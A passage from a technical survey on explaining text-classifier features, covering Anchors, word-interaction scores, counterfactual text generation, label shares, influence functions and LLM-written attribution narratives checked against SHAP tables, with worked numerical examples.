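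An accurate explanation would therefore be that reviewers who mention problems usually had none, so the model counts the word in a review's favour wherever it appears.

### Anchors

Other methods start from the model and look for combinations of words that affect its output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, in *Anchors* (2018), proposed explaining a prediction with a short rule. An anchor is a set of words that nearly always preserves the prediction, whatever happens to the rest of the text. If $x$ is the text, $f$ the classifier and $z$ a randomly altered copy of $x$, a set of words $A$ is an anchor when

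$$P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ contains } A\big) \geq 0.95$$

The threshold is usually 0.95. Among the sets that meet it, the method selects the one that applies to the most altered copies, usually the shortest.

"No" and "problems" together could form an anchor for a model that understands negation, but not for the classifiers of Qu and colleagues. The software alters a text by replacing words with a placeholder, and *A Sea of Words* (2022) points out that for TF-IDF models this is equivalent to deleting them. Deleting a stop word such as "no" doesn't change the classifiers' output, so Anchors never adds it to the rule. Anchors describes the model correctly here, but it can offer only "problems", perhaps with other positive words, which doesn't explain why "problems" is positive.

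Anchors can also mislead about combinations that the model does use. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) applied Anchors to artificial classifiers with known rules, including one that predicts "positive" only if a text contains both "very" and "good". The explanation changed when the number of times "very" occurred rose from four to five. If the software replaces each word outside the rule half the time, then with "good" fixed and four copies of "very", all four disappear with probability 1/16. "Good" alone therefore preserves the prediction 93.75% of the time, which is too low, so "very" has to join the rule. With five copies the probability is 1/32, and "good" alone reaches 96.9%, which is high enough to leave "very" out. The classifier needs both words in either case, and LIME identified both.

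When a text met both a two-word condition and a one-word condition, Anchors reported only the single word. Similarly, it might explain a prediction for a review containing "no problems" and "great" with "great" alone, even if the model responds to both.

### Interaction scores

Interaction scores measure how much two words contribute together beyond what each contributes separately. Suppose a model that understands negation gives a text log-odds of 0 with neither "no" nor "problems", 0 with "no" alone, −1.4 with "problems" alone and 2.2 with both. The interaction is

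$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{no}) - f(\text{problems}) + f(\text{neither}) = 2.2 - 0 + 1.4 + 0 = 3.6$$

The prediction then breaks down into −1.4 for "problems", 0 for "no" and +3.6 for the pair. SHAP has to divide the 3.6 between the words. "Problems" changes the log-odds by −1.4 if it is added first and by +2.2 if it is added after "no", so its SHAP value is the average, +0.4, and "no" gets the remaining +1.8. The reader again sees a positive score for "problems" without an explanation, although this model treats the word alone as negative.

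*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from a film review: "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the positive meaning comes from the two words together.

On the log-odds scale, a logistic regression adds up the contributions of individual words, so every interaction is zero apart from small effects of rescaling for review length. Interaction scores can therefore never explain Qu and colleagues' classifiers with the phrase "no problems". On the probability scale, the scores may be nonzero, but only because the same word adds less to a prediction already near 100%, which has nothing to do with grammar.

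In a longer text, the interaction between two words can depend on which other words are present. The Shapley interaction index averages the interaction over all possible sets of other words, much as SHAP averages the effect of a single word. Archipelago, a method by Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, measures the interaction only with the rest of the text present and with it absent. It then merges interacting words into groups and gives each group a single score, so "no problems" would get +2.2.

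Integrated Hessians, by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, is designed for neural networks, whose outputs change smoothly with the numbers that represent each word. It measures how the effect of one word changes as another changes, and adds up these measurements along a path from a blank input to the real one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as a continuous counterpart of the indices calculated by adding and removing whole words.

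Qu and colleagues object that scores for pairs of words resolve only simple cases such as negation. In principle the same calculation works for three or more words, but the computation required grows quickly.

### Interactions in large language models

A text of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and an exact calculation has to cover every subset of the words. *TT-FSI* (2026) greatly reduces the memory needed for one type of exact score, but its running time still roughly doubles with each added word.

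SPEX avoids the full search by assuming that only a few combinations matter, so it can fail when many do. It hides selected sets of words, records the model's output each time, and works out which combinations caused the changes. It chooses these sets using error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels. According to Kang and colleagues, this raised the practical limit from about 20 inputs to about 1,000, where an input may be a word, a sentence or part of an image. SPEX predicted the outputs of partly hidden texts up to 20% better than single-word methods did.

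In one example from Kang and colleagues, the words that matter are too far apart to form a phrase. They gave GPT-4o mini an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences, together with "pulling" and "lever", jointly pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the familiar version of the puzzle. That is a reasonable guess, but it comes from their knowledge of the original puzzle, and the scores show only which words acted together.

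The main obstacle is how many times the model has to run. SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for a text with 100 inputs, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method that needs about a tenth as many for equally accurate explanations. In sentiment analysis and image captioning, the researchers found that when a large combination of inputs was important, on average more than 80% of the combinations formed by dropping one member were important too. Their method relies on this pattern. Decision trees are good at learning such nested patterns, so ProxySPEX trains a set of trees to imitate the language model on partly hidden texts, then extracts the interactions from the trees. Even so, explaining a single 256-word review takes 16,384 runs at the most thorough setting they tested.

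Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, introduced ProxySHAP, which had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. It extracts interactions from the trees much faster and can correct for differences between the trees and the real model. The correction becomes noisy as texts get longer and combinations larger, so they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. A typical review has more inputs than that, so its scores describe the trees rather than the language model. Before relying on the scores, it is worth checking how well the trees predict the language model's outputs on versions of the text, with words hidden, that they were not trained on.

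Methods based on second derivatives need fewer runs but work less well on long texts. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports 1,230 seconds for 1,000 texts of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Splitting the texts into overlapping windows cut this to 690 seconds with a modest loss of quality. But words that never share a window, such as "trolley" and "lever" far apart in a long document, can no longer interact.

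All these methods explain one text at a time. To explain "problems" in general, someone would have to run them on many reviews and count which combinations recur.

### Words that are missing from the text

Deleting words is a crude way to explore a text. In *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023) point out that it produces broken sentences, on which the classifier may behave unusually, and that it yields too few versions of a short text. A four-word review has only 16, including the original and the empty one.

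An alternative is to generate similar texts that someone might really have written. *XPROAX* (Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi, 2021) does this with a neural network that turns a text into 128 numbers and can turn such numbers back into text. The method first finds the 25 real texts most similar to the original that the classifier gives the opposite label. It explores the space between pairs of these, then moves from there towards the original in small steps, generating a text at each step. Finally, like LIME, it fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. Because the generated texts contain new words, the linear model also scores words absent from the original.

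For the negative review "would not recommend", one such word was "definitely". Replacing "not" with it gives "would definitely recommend", which the classifier labelled positive. A random forest labelled another review, "fries are n't worth coming back", as positive. LIME and XPROAX both attributed this to "worth", but XPROAX also listed "not" as a strong negative word missing from the review. Replacing "n't" with "not" changed the prediction to negative.

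Cai and colleagues take this as proof that the forest can handle negation when the writer spells it out, but the forest may have learned something simpler, that "not" is common in bad reviews. It used TF-IDF weights, and if these were for single words, they did not show what "not" applied to. And "n't" probably never reached the forest, because scikit-learn's TF-IDF tool splits it into "n" and "t" by default and discards single letters. Preprocessing would then have removed the negation, as it does with "no problems".

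Using one neural network to explain another leaves the first unexplained. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2024) describes XPROB, which does not use a neural generator. XPROB starts from 80 real texts for which the classifier makes the opposite prediction, and inserts words from the text being explained, one at a time. It uses word counts from 20,000 other texts to choose where each word fits best. For a positive Amazon review title, XPROB listed "ridiculous" and "but" as influential words missing from it. In one generated text, praise for the product came before "but" and criticism after it, and the classifier, a BERT model, labelled the text negative.

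To compare methods, the researchers edited Amazon titles as each explanation suggested, deleting words that supported the prediction and inserting words that opposed it. BERT's confidence fell by an average of 0.58 with both XPROAX and XPROB, and by 0.35 with LIME. XPROAX took about 9 seconds per title, XPROB 1 second and LIME 0.16 seconds. The test favours methods that can suggest new words, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. That cannot fully explain the gap, though, because confidence fell by only 0.36 with ABELE, an older generator-based method that also suggests new words.

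The evidence so far comes from review titles and restaurant reviews of at most 16 words. Realistic alternatives to a full product review are harder to generate, and Cai and colleagues leave long texts to future work.

### How neighbouring colours affect readers

Even when a method finds the right combination of words, many displays colour words one at a time, and readers combine the colours in their own way. In their Wikipedia experiments, Jacovi and colleagues also examined whether a neighbouring word's influence depends on how the two words are related. They treated adjacent words as a phrase if the words formed a grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often.

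With random colours, a word's rating moved towards the importance of its left-hand neighbour if the two formed a phrase (assimilation), and away from the importance of a neighbour on either side that was not in a phrase with it (contrast). With SHAP values, the effect within phrases came from the right-hand neighbour instead, with assimilation for faintly coloured words and contrast for moderately coloured ones. A designer would find it hard to correct for a bias that changes direction like this.

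The effects of neighbouring words were also small. With random colours, the F statistic was about 581 for a word's own colour and no more than 1.5 for any effect of a neighbour. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should keep scoring single words. Their experiments give a reason to try scoring phrases, but they did not test whether readers would interpret phrase scores more accurately.

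### Patterns that no phrase contains

Some features remain puzzling even with perfect phrases. For "fit", the mining algorithm could find "does not fit" in negative reviews of car parts and "perfect fit" in positive ones. But the feature is puzzling because of the satisfied buyers who never mention fit, and phrases can't reveal them because their reviews don't contain the word.

"Chicago" is even harder to explain this way. Phrases such as "hotel in Chicago" are ordinary in any hotel review, so a filter for fake-sounding phrases would find nothing. A difference appears only when someone compares many genuine reviews with many fake ones.

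## Explaining a feature by the training data

Training-data explanations let readers compare many texts at once, at different levels of detail. A label share summarises all the training texts that contain a feature, and sampled examples show some of those texts in full. Influence scores rank individual texts by their effect on the model.

### Label shares

A word's label share is the proportion of training texts containing the word that have a particular label. Qu and colleagues showed it as a pie chart. For the invented counts for "problems", the chart would be 62% positive.

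To interpret a share, a reader also needs the share of positive reviews in all the training data. In the balanced datasets of Qu and colleagues this is 50%, so 62% makes "problems" a positive sign. If 80% of all reviews were positive, 62% would make it a negative sign, because the odds of a positive review would be 1.6 to 1 with the word and 4 to 1 overall. A share is also more precise when it comes from more texts. A share of 62% from 1,000 reviews is accurate to about 3 percentage points. Five positive reviews out of eight give almost the same share, but the true figure could be from about 25% to 91%.

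The same counts can also help explain words like "fit". Suppose "fit" occurs in 2,000 of 100,000 positive reviews of car products and in 6,000 of 100,000 negative ones. Then 25% of the reviews that mention it are positive. Saying instead that 6% of unhappy buyers and only 2% of happy buyers mention fit draws attention to the 98% of happy buyers who don't.

A word's label share can suggest the opposite sign from its coefficient, as it did for "replacement" because of "broke". An adjusted comparison avoids this by accounting for the other words. The analyst trains the model without the word, averages its predicted probabilities over the reviews that contain the word, and compares that average with the share of those reviews that are actually positive. If the model without "replacement" predicts 19% positive for those reviews and 25% really are positive, the word's coefficient should be positive.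 For logistic regression with yes-or-no features, the sign of this difference always matches the sign of the coefficient. With TF-IDF features, both averages must give more weight to reviews in which the word has a higher TF-IDF value.

Neither version gives a reason. Qu and colleagues warn that people who see only the numbers may accept that a model is right without understanding why.

### Sampled examples

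For each word, Qu and colleagues also drew 25 positive and 25 negative reviews at random from the training reviews that contained it. Under the invented counts for "problems", about 22 of the 25 positive reviews would have "no" or "without" before the word, compared with about 4 of the 25 negative ones. A random sample contains patterns roughly as often as the data do, so a neutral phrase such as "it is quite heavy" is as likely to appear as an equally common phrase that sounds like praise.

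However, someone who reads 25 reviews with each label cannot tell from them which label is more common. Examples alone did not significantly improve participants' guesses about a word's direction.

Samples of this size are also too small to show subtle patterns reliably. A pattern present in 10% of the reviews has a 93% chance of appearing at least once among 25, but a pattern present in 2% has only a 40% chance. Suppose that 60% of fake hotel reviews containing "Chicago" give the hotel's full name and 40% of genuine ones do. In about one comparison in ten, the full name would appear in at least as many of the 25 genuine reviews as the 25 fake ones. The reader would also have to think of counting full names. Checking 25 fake and 25 genuine reviews for each of the 30 words in the hotel study would mean reading 1,500 reviews, which is one reason to give such samples to a language model instead.

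### Influence functions

A random sample doesn't account for how much each review affected the model. Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how the prediction for a test text would change if one training example were missing. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them from robust statistics to explain predictions in machine learning.

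Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss on example $z$, a measure of how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ predicts that example's label. For a classifier it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the label. Training on $n$ examples finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss, where the average gradient is zero. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. If example $z$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the new optimum satisfies

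$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta) = 0$$

The first term is zero at the old parameters. If the parameters move by a small amount $\Delta$, it changes by about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. To first order, then,

$$H\Delta + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \Delta = -\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

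Removing the example means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying the resulting $\Delta$ by the gradient of the test loss gives the estimated change in that loss:

$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A positive result means the training example was helpful, since removing it would make the test prediction worse, and a negative result means it was harmful.

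The test gradient shows which parameters affect this prediction. In a single-word model without a constant, these are the coefficients of the words in the test text. The training gradient measures how strongly the training example pushes each parameter to change, and it is large when the model predicts that example badly. The inverse Hessian accounts for how much the other training examples limit that change. The same push changes a coefficient more when few examples depend on it, as with a rare word.

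The inverse Hessian also allows a training example to count as harmful even when it has the same label as the test example. Koh and Liang found that without it, every training image of the same digit as the test image counted as helpful, because pixel values are never negative. The same would happen with TF-IDF weights, which are also never negative.

### A worked case

Suppose a logistic regression has a single coefficient, for "problems", and no constant or penalty. Ten training reviews contain the word, eight of them positive and two negative. Training then sets the coefficient to $\ln 4 = 1.39$, so that a review with the word has an 80% probability of being positive.

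The gradient of a review that contains the word is $-(1 - 0.8) = -0.2$ if it is positive and $0.8$ if it is negative. Each of the ten reviews adds $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ to $nH$, which makes 1.6. Reviews without the word add nothing. For a test review with "problems" that the model classifies as positive, removing one positive training review should change the loss by $(-0.2)(-0.2)/1.6 = 0.025$. Removing a negative one should change it by $(-0.2)(0.8)/1.6 = -0.1$. The same method without the test gradient estimates the change in the coefficient itself:

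| Review removed | Loss, estimated | Loss, retrained | Coefficient, estimated | Coefficient, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | +0.025 | +0.028 | −0.125 | −0.134 |
| One negative | −0.100 | −0.105 | +0.500 | +0.693 |

The estimates are accurate for the loss but less accurate for the coefficient when a negative review is removed, because there are only two negative reviews, and removing one is a large change.

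All eight positive reviews have the same influence, whether they contain "no more problems" or, through a rating mistake, "nothing but problems". This accurately reflects a model that uses only single words, but the reader cannot use the ranking to find the negation. If the software sorts by the size of the effect, the list of reviews explaining a positive prediction begins with the two negative reviews.

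In a real model, the Hessian requires the most computation, since with 20,000 words it has 400 million entries. Koh and Liang avoid inverting it by computing the product of $H^{-1}$ and the test gradient once for each prediction, then multiplying the result by every training gradient. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the results of retraining.

### Why the same outliers keep returning

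A training example that the model predicts badly has a large gradient, which increases its influence on every test text that shares its features. The same few outliers and mislabelled examples therefore rank as the most influential for many unrelated predictions.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, corrected for this by dividing each score by the size of the change that the example makes to the whole model:

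$$\frac{\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)}{\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\rVert}$$

This method finds the training example that would affect the prediction most for a fixed amount of change to the parameters, rather than the one that affects it most overall. A second version limits the change in the model's predictions instead, and divides the example's influence on the prediction by the square root of its influence on itself.

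Suppose the model also has a coefficient for "refund", and it gives a five-star review containing both words only a 5% chance of being positive. This odd review pulls on both coefficients with a strength of 0.95. An ordinary five-star review that contains only "problems" pulls on one coefficient with a strength of 0.2. If the Hessian weights the two coefficients equally, the odd review has 4.75 times as much influence on a new review that contains only "problems". But it also moves the model further, by $0.95\sqrt{2} = 1.34$ against 0.2. Dividing by these distances gives corrected scores of $0.2 \times 0.95/1.34 = 0.14$ for the odd review and $0.2 \times 0.2/0.2 = 0.20$ for the ordinary one, so the ordinary review now ranks first.

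Barshan and colleagues explained 10,000 test predictions of a logistic regression on handwritten digits. Plain influence chose only 2,704 different training images as the top example, and the model gave those images' correct labels an average probability of 17%. The second version of RelatIF chose 8,776 different images, with an average probability of 94%. Its top examples affected the test loss only a little less. In a sample of 100 test images, removing the top example and retraining raised the loss by 0.0106 with plain influence and by about 0.0085 with RelatIF. Removing RelatIF's examples changed the parameters only a tenth as much.

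Barshan and colleagues also tried RelatIF on a neural network that guesses the language of a surname from its letters. For the Russian name Vasyukov, plain influence returned six Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese, including Tokovoi and Nasikan. RelatIF returned names such as Gasyukov and Tzarakov. Most readers would guess from these that the ending "kov" matters, though Barshan and colleagues did not test this. They note that someone looking for errors in the data may well prefer to see the outliers too.

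### Choosing a small set of examples

The highest-ranked examples may also be near-copies of each other. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, proposed a way to score a set of examples as a whole. They try to reproduce the gradient of the test text, $g$, as a weighted average of the gradients of the $k$ selected examples:

$$\text{score} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert g - \sum_{i=1}^{k} t_i g_i\rVert^2}, \qquad t_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} t_i = 1$$

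They average the numerator and the denominator over test texts and report the ratio in decibels. At 0 dB, the selection reproduces the gradient no better than a list of zeros would, and the squared error falls to a tenth with every 10 dB above that.

Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three small language models on a collection of instructions and answers, then explained 1,000 outputs using a pool of about 86,600 training examples. They ranked the pool with two influence methods based on gradients, and with BM25, a search-engine formula that scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. They also tried a strategy that picks from the 100 highest-ranked examples and balances rank against coverage, so that the selection represents the varied examples in that group. These are the scores for ten examples:

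| Selection | Influence methods | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | −22.9 and −22.3 dB | 22.2 dB |
| Rank balanced equally with coverage | −20.3 and −20.2 dB | 30.0 dB |
| Random | −2.6 dB | −2.6 dB |
| Lowest-ranked | −0.1 dB | −1.0 dB |

The examples that the influence methods ranked as most influential did about 20 dB worse than random ones, and coverage improved the result by only 2 to 3 dB. Coverage improved BM25's result by almost 8 dB, while DIVINE, an earlier method that aims for diversity, improved it by 1.5 dB.

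The scoring rule probably explains part of the poor result for influence. The weights must add up to one, so the score penalises examples with gradients much longer than the test gradient, and influence rankings favour long gradients. Without this constraint, no selection could score below 0 dB, because setting all the weights to zero would give exactly that score. The lowest-ranked examples probably do well because their gradients are short and add little error, but these examples aren't necessarily informative to a reader.

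BM25's success is harder to dismiss because BM25 does not use the model's gradients, which the score depends on. To check the score, Schoenegger and Roth trained each model for one step on the selected examples and measured whether its original output became more likely than after a step on random examples. The correlation between this change and the score was 0.09 across all selections, but 0.58 among those scoring above 0 dB. The influence-based selections averaged below 0 dB, so the check mostly supports the choice of similar texts. It does not show that those texts shaped the model during its original training, and the study did not test whether the selections helped people.

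### Showing which words in an example matter

Even a well-chosen review may contain 100 words, and the reader has to guess which of them made it influential. For logistic regression, each word's contribution is easy to calculate, because once a training example's prediction error is known, its influence is a sum over its words. In the "refund" example, the odd review influences a test review containing only "problems" entirely through that word.

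*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to neural networks. One version of its method measures how an example's influence would change if each of its words were changed slightly, and highlights the words with the largest effects. To find patterns across many examples, it takes the top word from each of the most and least influential ones and counts how often each word appears.

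One test used film reviews that contained a numerical rating, such as "8/10". A BERT classifier relied on these numbers, and inverting the rating changed 34% of its predictions. RelatIF combined with word highlighting placed a number among its top five words for 98% of the test reviews. The better of two methods that score only the words of the test review did so for 78%. RelatIF without highlighting, which counts all words in the influential training reviews equally, did so for 0%.

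Highlighting training examples can also reveal a pattern that is invisible in the test text. Highlighted shared words stand out in training examples where only some words overlap, but not in a test text where all the words of one sentence also occur in the other. The best version of the method picked a shared word as the most important one in 81% of the cases with partial overlap, compared with 17% for a random choice.

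A person has to recognise other patterns. In a dataset of yes-or-no questions, Pezeshkpour and colleagues noticed that the most influential training examples for questions like "Is X the same as Y?" often had the same form. To check their guess that this form mattered, they changed "the same as" to "different from" in the test questions. This should have reversed every answer, but it reversed only 23%.

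Their small user study points to the same difficulty. Nine graduate students tried to name words that the researchers had planted in the data. They were right 3.7% of the time with influential examples alone and 47% of the time with highlighted ones.

### From one prediction to a feature

Influence functions explain a single prediction, but here we want to know why the word "problems" has a positive coefficient. For a linear model, we can measure each training review's influence on the coefficient instead of on the test loss, as in the last two columns of the worked table, and rank the reviews by how much each one raised or lowered it. A neural network has no such coefficient, so we would have to average influence over many test texts that contain the word.

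A single review rarely matters much to a feature that thousands of reviews contain. It is more useful to estimate the effect of removing a whole group, such as all the reviews in which "no" or "without" comes before "problems". Adding up the estimated influences of single reviews is unreliable for this. In the worked case, the estimates add up to an increase of 1.0 in the coefficient if both negative reviews are removed, but the coefficient would have no finite value, because every remaining review with the word is positive. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added a second-order term to the estimate, which brought it closer to the results of retraining for linear models.

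With a model as small as logistic regression, it is simpler to remove the group and retrain. If the coefficient of "problems" turns negative without the negated reviews, those reviews are the reason it was positive. Someone has to name the group before running this test, and phrases or sampled examples can suggest one.

### Deep networks and large language models

The derivation assumes that training reached a unique lowest point of the loss, which is true of logistic regression with a penalty but not of neural networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared estimates with the results of retraining on a small dataset of flower measurements, where they could calculate the Hessian exactly. For a tiny network, the rank correlation was 0.97 when training included a penalty on large parameters and 0.51 when it didn't. Widening a network from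 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and greater depth also made the estimates worse. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, even the effects measured by retraining were noisy, so explanations based on estimates of those effects are unlikely to be stable.

The evidence for large language models is mixed. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test with GPT-2-type models, which are small by current standards. They trained one model on all the data and another on the same data without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as reflexive pronouns. They kept the test sentences that only the first model got right, then counted how many of the ten most influential training sentences had the property.

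The best influence method reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives like "himself". It reached 35% for facts about the world on one collection of texts and 26% on Wikipedia. Plain word matching with BM25 found the reflexives every time, but did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the four grammatical patterns. All these figures depend on comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect version, and someone explaining an ordinary output may not have an incorrect version.

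Many of the other influential sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the Wikipedia model's top examples mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, so most of them didn't state the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite work by Kowal and others, who measured influence on a concept inside the model instead of on the loss for one output. That method found examples of the intended trait more directly, which is closer to what explaining a feature requires.

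The choice of method strongly affects which examples a reader sees. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. Rankings based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models and shared words agreed little, and how much they agreed depended on the task. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, found that none was best at everything and that simple baselines were sometimes good enough. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data.

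Newer methods try to avoid the Hessian. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model towards its own output and away from it, then look for the training texts whose loss changes most. They report better results than earlier methods on measures of influence, but call the underlying question a fundamental open problem. Counting labels and reading a random sample avoid these difficulties for a feature of a text classifier, because neither requires estimating what happened during training.

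### What practitioners want

In *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues interviewed six developers and four users of machine learning in areas such as health care and recruitment. None of the ten used explanations that trace predictions to training data, and most were unfamiliar with the idea.

The developers spent much of their time on data quality and wanted help finding wrong labels, missing values and unusual cases. One who built health models doubted that a single example from a large dataset would be informative and preferred information at the "collection level". *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up survey of 31 developers that found the same general preference for groups of examples. Developers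 also wanted stable explanations that let them investigate their own suspicions about the data. Label shares and grouped examples fit these preferences better than a ranking of single texts, but the samples were small and the interviewees came from the researchers' own network.

Users who worked with chatbots hoped for examples that would help them ask better questions. A doctor wanted to see cases similar to the patient's, to judge how far to trust a prediction. But the doctor also called looking into the training data a luxury and said there was hardly time to look at explanations at all.

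## Turning attribution scores into prose

Attribution narratives, in which a language model puts the scores into prose, take less than a minute to read, so they suit readers like the doctor who hardly had time to look at explanations. Good language models report most scores correctly, but they make more mistakes with unintuitive features, which most need explaining. The models also add their own reasons, which nobody can check against the scores.

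### From a table to a paragraph

The oldest method is a template, such as "The word ___ raised the probability of a positive review". Software fills the blank from the table of scores, so a correctly programmed template can't misreport them, but the resulting prose is repetitive. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus et al., 2023) compared templated explanations of text classifiers with explanations written by GPT-3.5. People rated GPT-3.5's explanations by far the highest and found the templated ones less helpful, but only the templated ones reported the scores faithfully.

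In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write what they call SHAPstories. The prompt describes the dataset and its features, explains what SHAP values are, and gives the predicted class and whether the prediction was right. It ends with a table of each feature's value and SHAP value. GPT-4 must then write a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about the most important features.

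One example published by Martens and colleagues explains why a model turned down a loan applicant. It reads smoothly, but it places the applicant in "their own house" when the table lists the housing as rented, and it calls savings of less than 100 marks "significant". They printed GPT-4's first answer rather than picking a good one, so such errors may have been common with that model. Someone who sees only the story can't notice them. In a survey of the general public, participants called the SHAPstories convincing in 93% of cases, which measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

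Later prompts are more detailed. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) give the language model only the four features with the largest SHAP values, along with each feature's average in the training data and a short description. They instruct it to make the order and direction of the features clear, and to suggest briefly why each one could have had its effect. When they gave four language models the same data with only a minimal prompt, the share of features in the right order fell by 13 to 19 percentage points.

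### A worked example

Take an invented review of a car product: "Great wipers for the money. They went on in five minutes and I have had no problems since. The box was damaged." Suppose a single-word classifier like those of Qu and colleagues produces these SHAP values on the log-odds scale:

| Rank | Word | TF-IDF weight | Average weight | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | great | 0.25 | 0.05 | +0.80 |
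| 2 | problems | 0.30 | 0.01 | +0.58 |
| 3 | damaged | 0.31 | 0.01 | −0.48 |
| 4 | minutes | 0.32 | 0.01 | +0.31 |
| 5 | money | 0.22 | 0.02 | −0.20 |

The scores add up to 1.01. If the average prediction is 50% and the other words have negligible scores, the odds of a positive review are $e^{1.01}$, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%.

A faithful narrative could be: "The model gives this review a 73% chance of being positive. 'Great' raised the prediction most, followed by 'problems'. 'Damaged' had the third-largest effect and lowered it. 'Minutes' raised it a little, and 'money' lowered it a little." The first sentence repeats the prediction, and the table supports the rest.

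A language model that has to supply reasons might write this instead:

| Sentence | Does the table support it? |
|---|---|
| "The second most important word was 'problems', which raised the prediction." | Yes |
| "The model recognised that 'no problems' means the wipers work." | No, and it is false, because the model never receives "no" |
| "Buyers who mention problems usually do so to say they had none." | No, although someone could check it by counting reviews |
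| "People who had trouble with earlier products are easier to please." | No, this is an invented reason about buyers |

The second narrative is more satisfying to read, but it makes four statements in the same confident tone: one restates the table, one is a false claim about the model, one is a claim about the data that may well be true, and one is amateur psychology.

### Checking a narrative against the table

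Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues automated the comparison. A second language model reads the narrative and records the rank, direction and value that it gives for each feature, along with any reason. Ordinary code then compares the first three with the table. For each of them,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{features reported correctly}}{\text{features for which the narrative gives this information}}$$

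If a narrative about the wipers covered all five words but said that "problems" lowered the prediction, its sign accuracy would be 4/5, or 80%. If it swapped "great" and "problems" in the ranking, its rank accuracy would be 3/5, or 60%, because two words would be in the wrong place.

The second narrative in the example gets 100% for sign and rank, despite its false claim about "no problems". The code checks against the table only what the narrative reports about "problems", and that part is correct. A measure of completeness would at least show how much the narrative leaves out. *NEURON* (2026), a system for clinical explanations, reports a "SHAP-mass coverage" of 0.942 for its narratives. If this is the share of the total absolute SHAP value that belongs to the features mentioned, the second narrative would get 0.58/2.37, or about 0.24. But mentioning the other four words would raise this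 to 1 without removing any of the invented claims.

The extraction step is fairly reliable. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values in 60 tables before a language model wrote about them, and the checker found errors in all 60 narratives. It also flagged 8 of 60 narratives written by the researchers, and 7 of those 8 contained a mistake or an ambiguity.

In the main comparison, four language models got 96 to 100% of signs, 82 to 98% of ranks and 96 to 100% of values right. The researchers' own narratives got 97 to 98% of signs, 94 to 97% of ranks and 93 to 95% of values right. The language models were therefore about as accurate as the researchers, except that some got more ranks wrong.

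Such accuracy figures understate a reader's chance of getting a narrative with an error. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) started with 100 narratives about four features each. About 90% of the ranks, 96% of the signs and 99% of the values were correct, but 30 of the 100 narratives had at least one error. This set was the worst of four, chosen deliberately to leave room for improvement.

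Newer evidence shows a wide gap between language models. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five of them explain 400 unfavourable decisions, such as refused loans and promotions. Each narrative had to cover three features:

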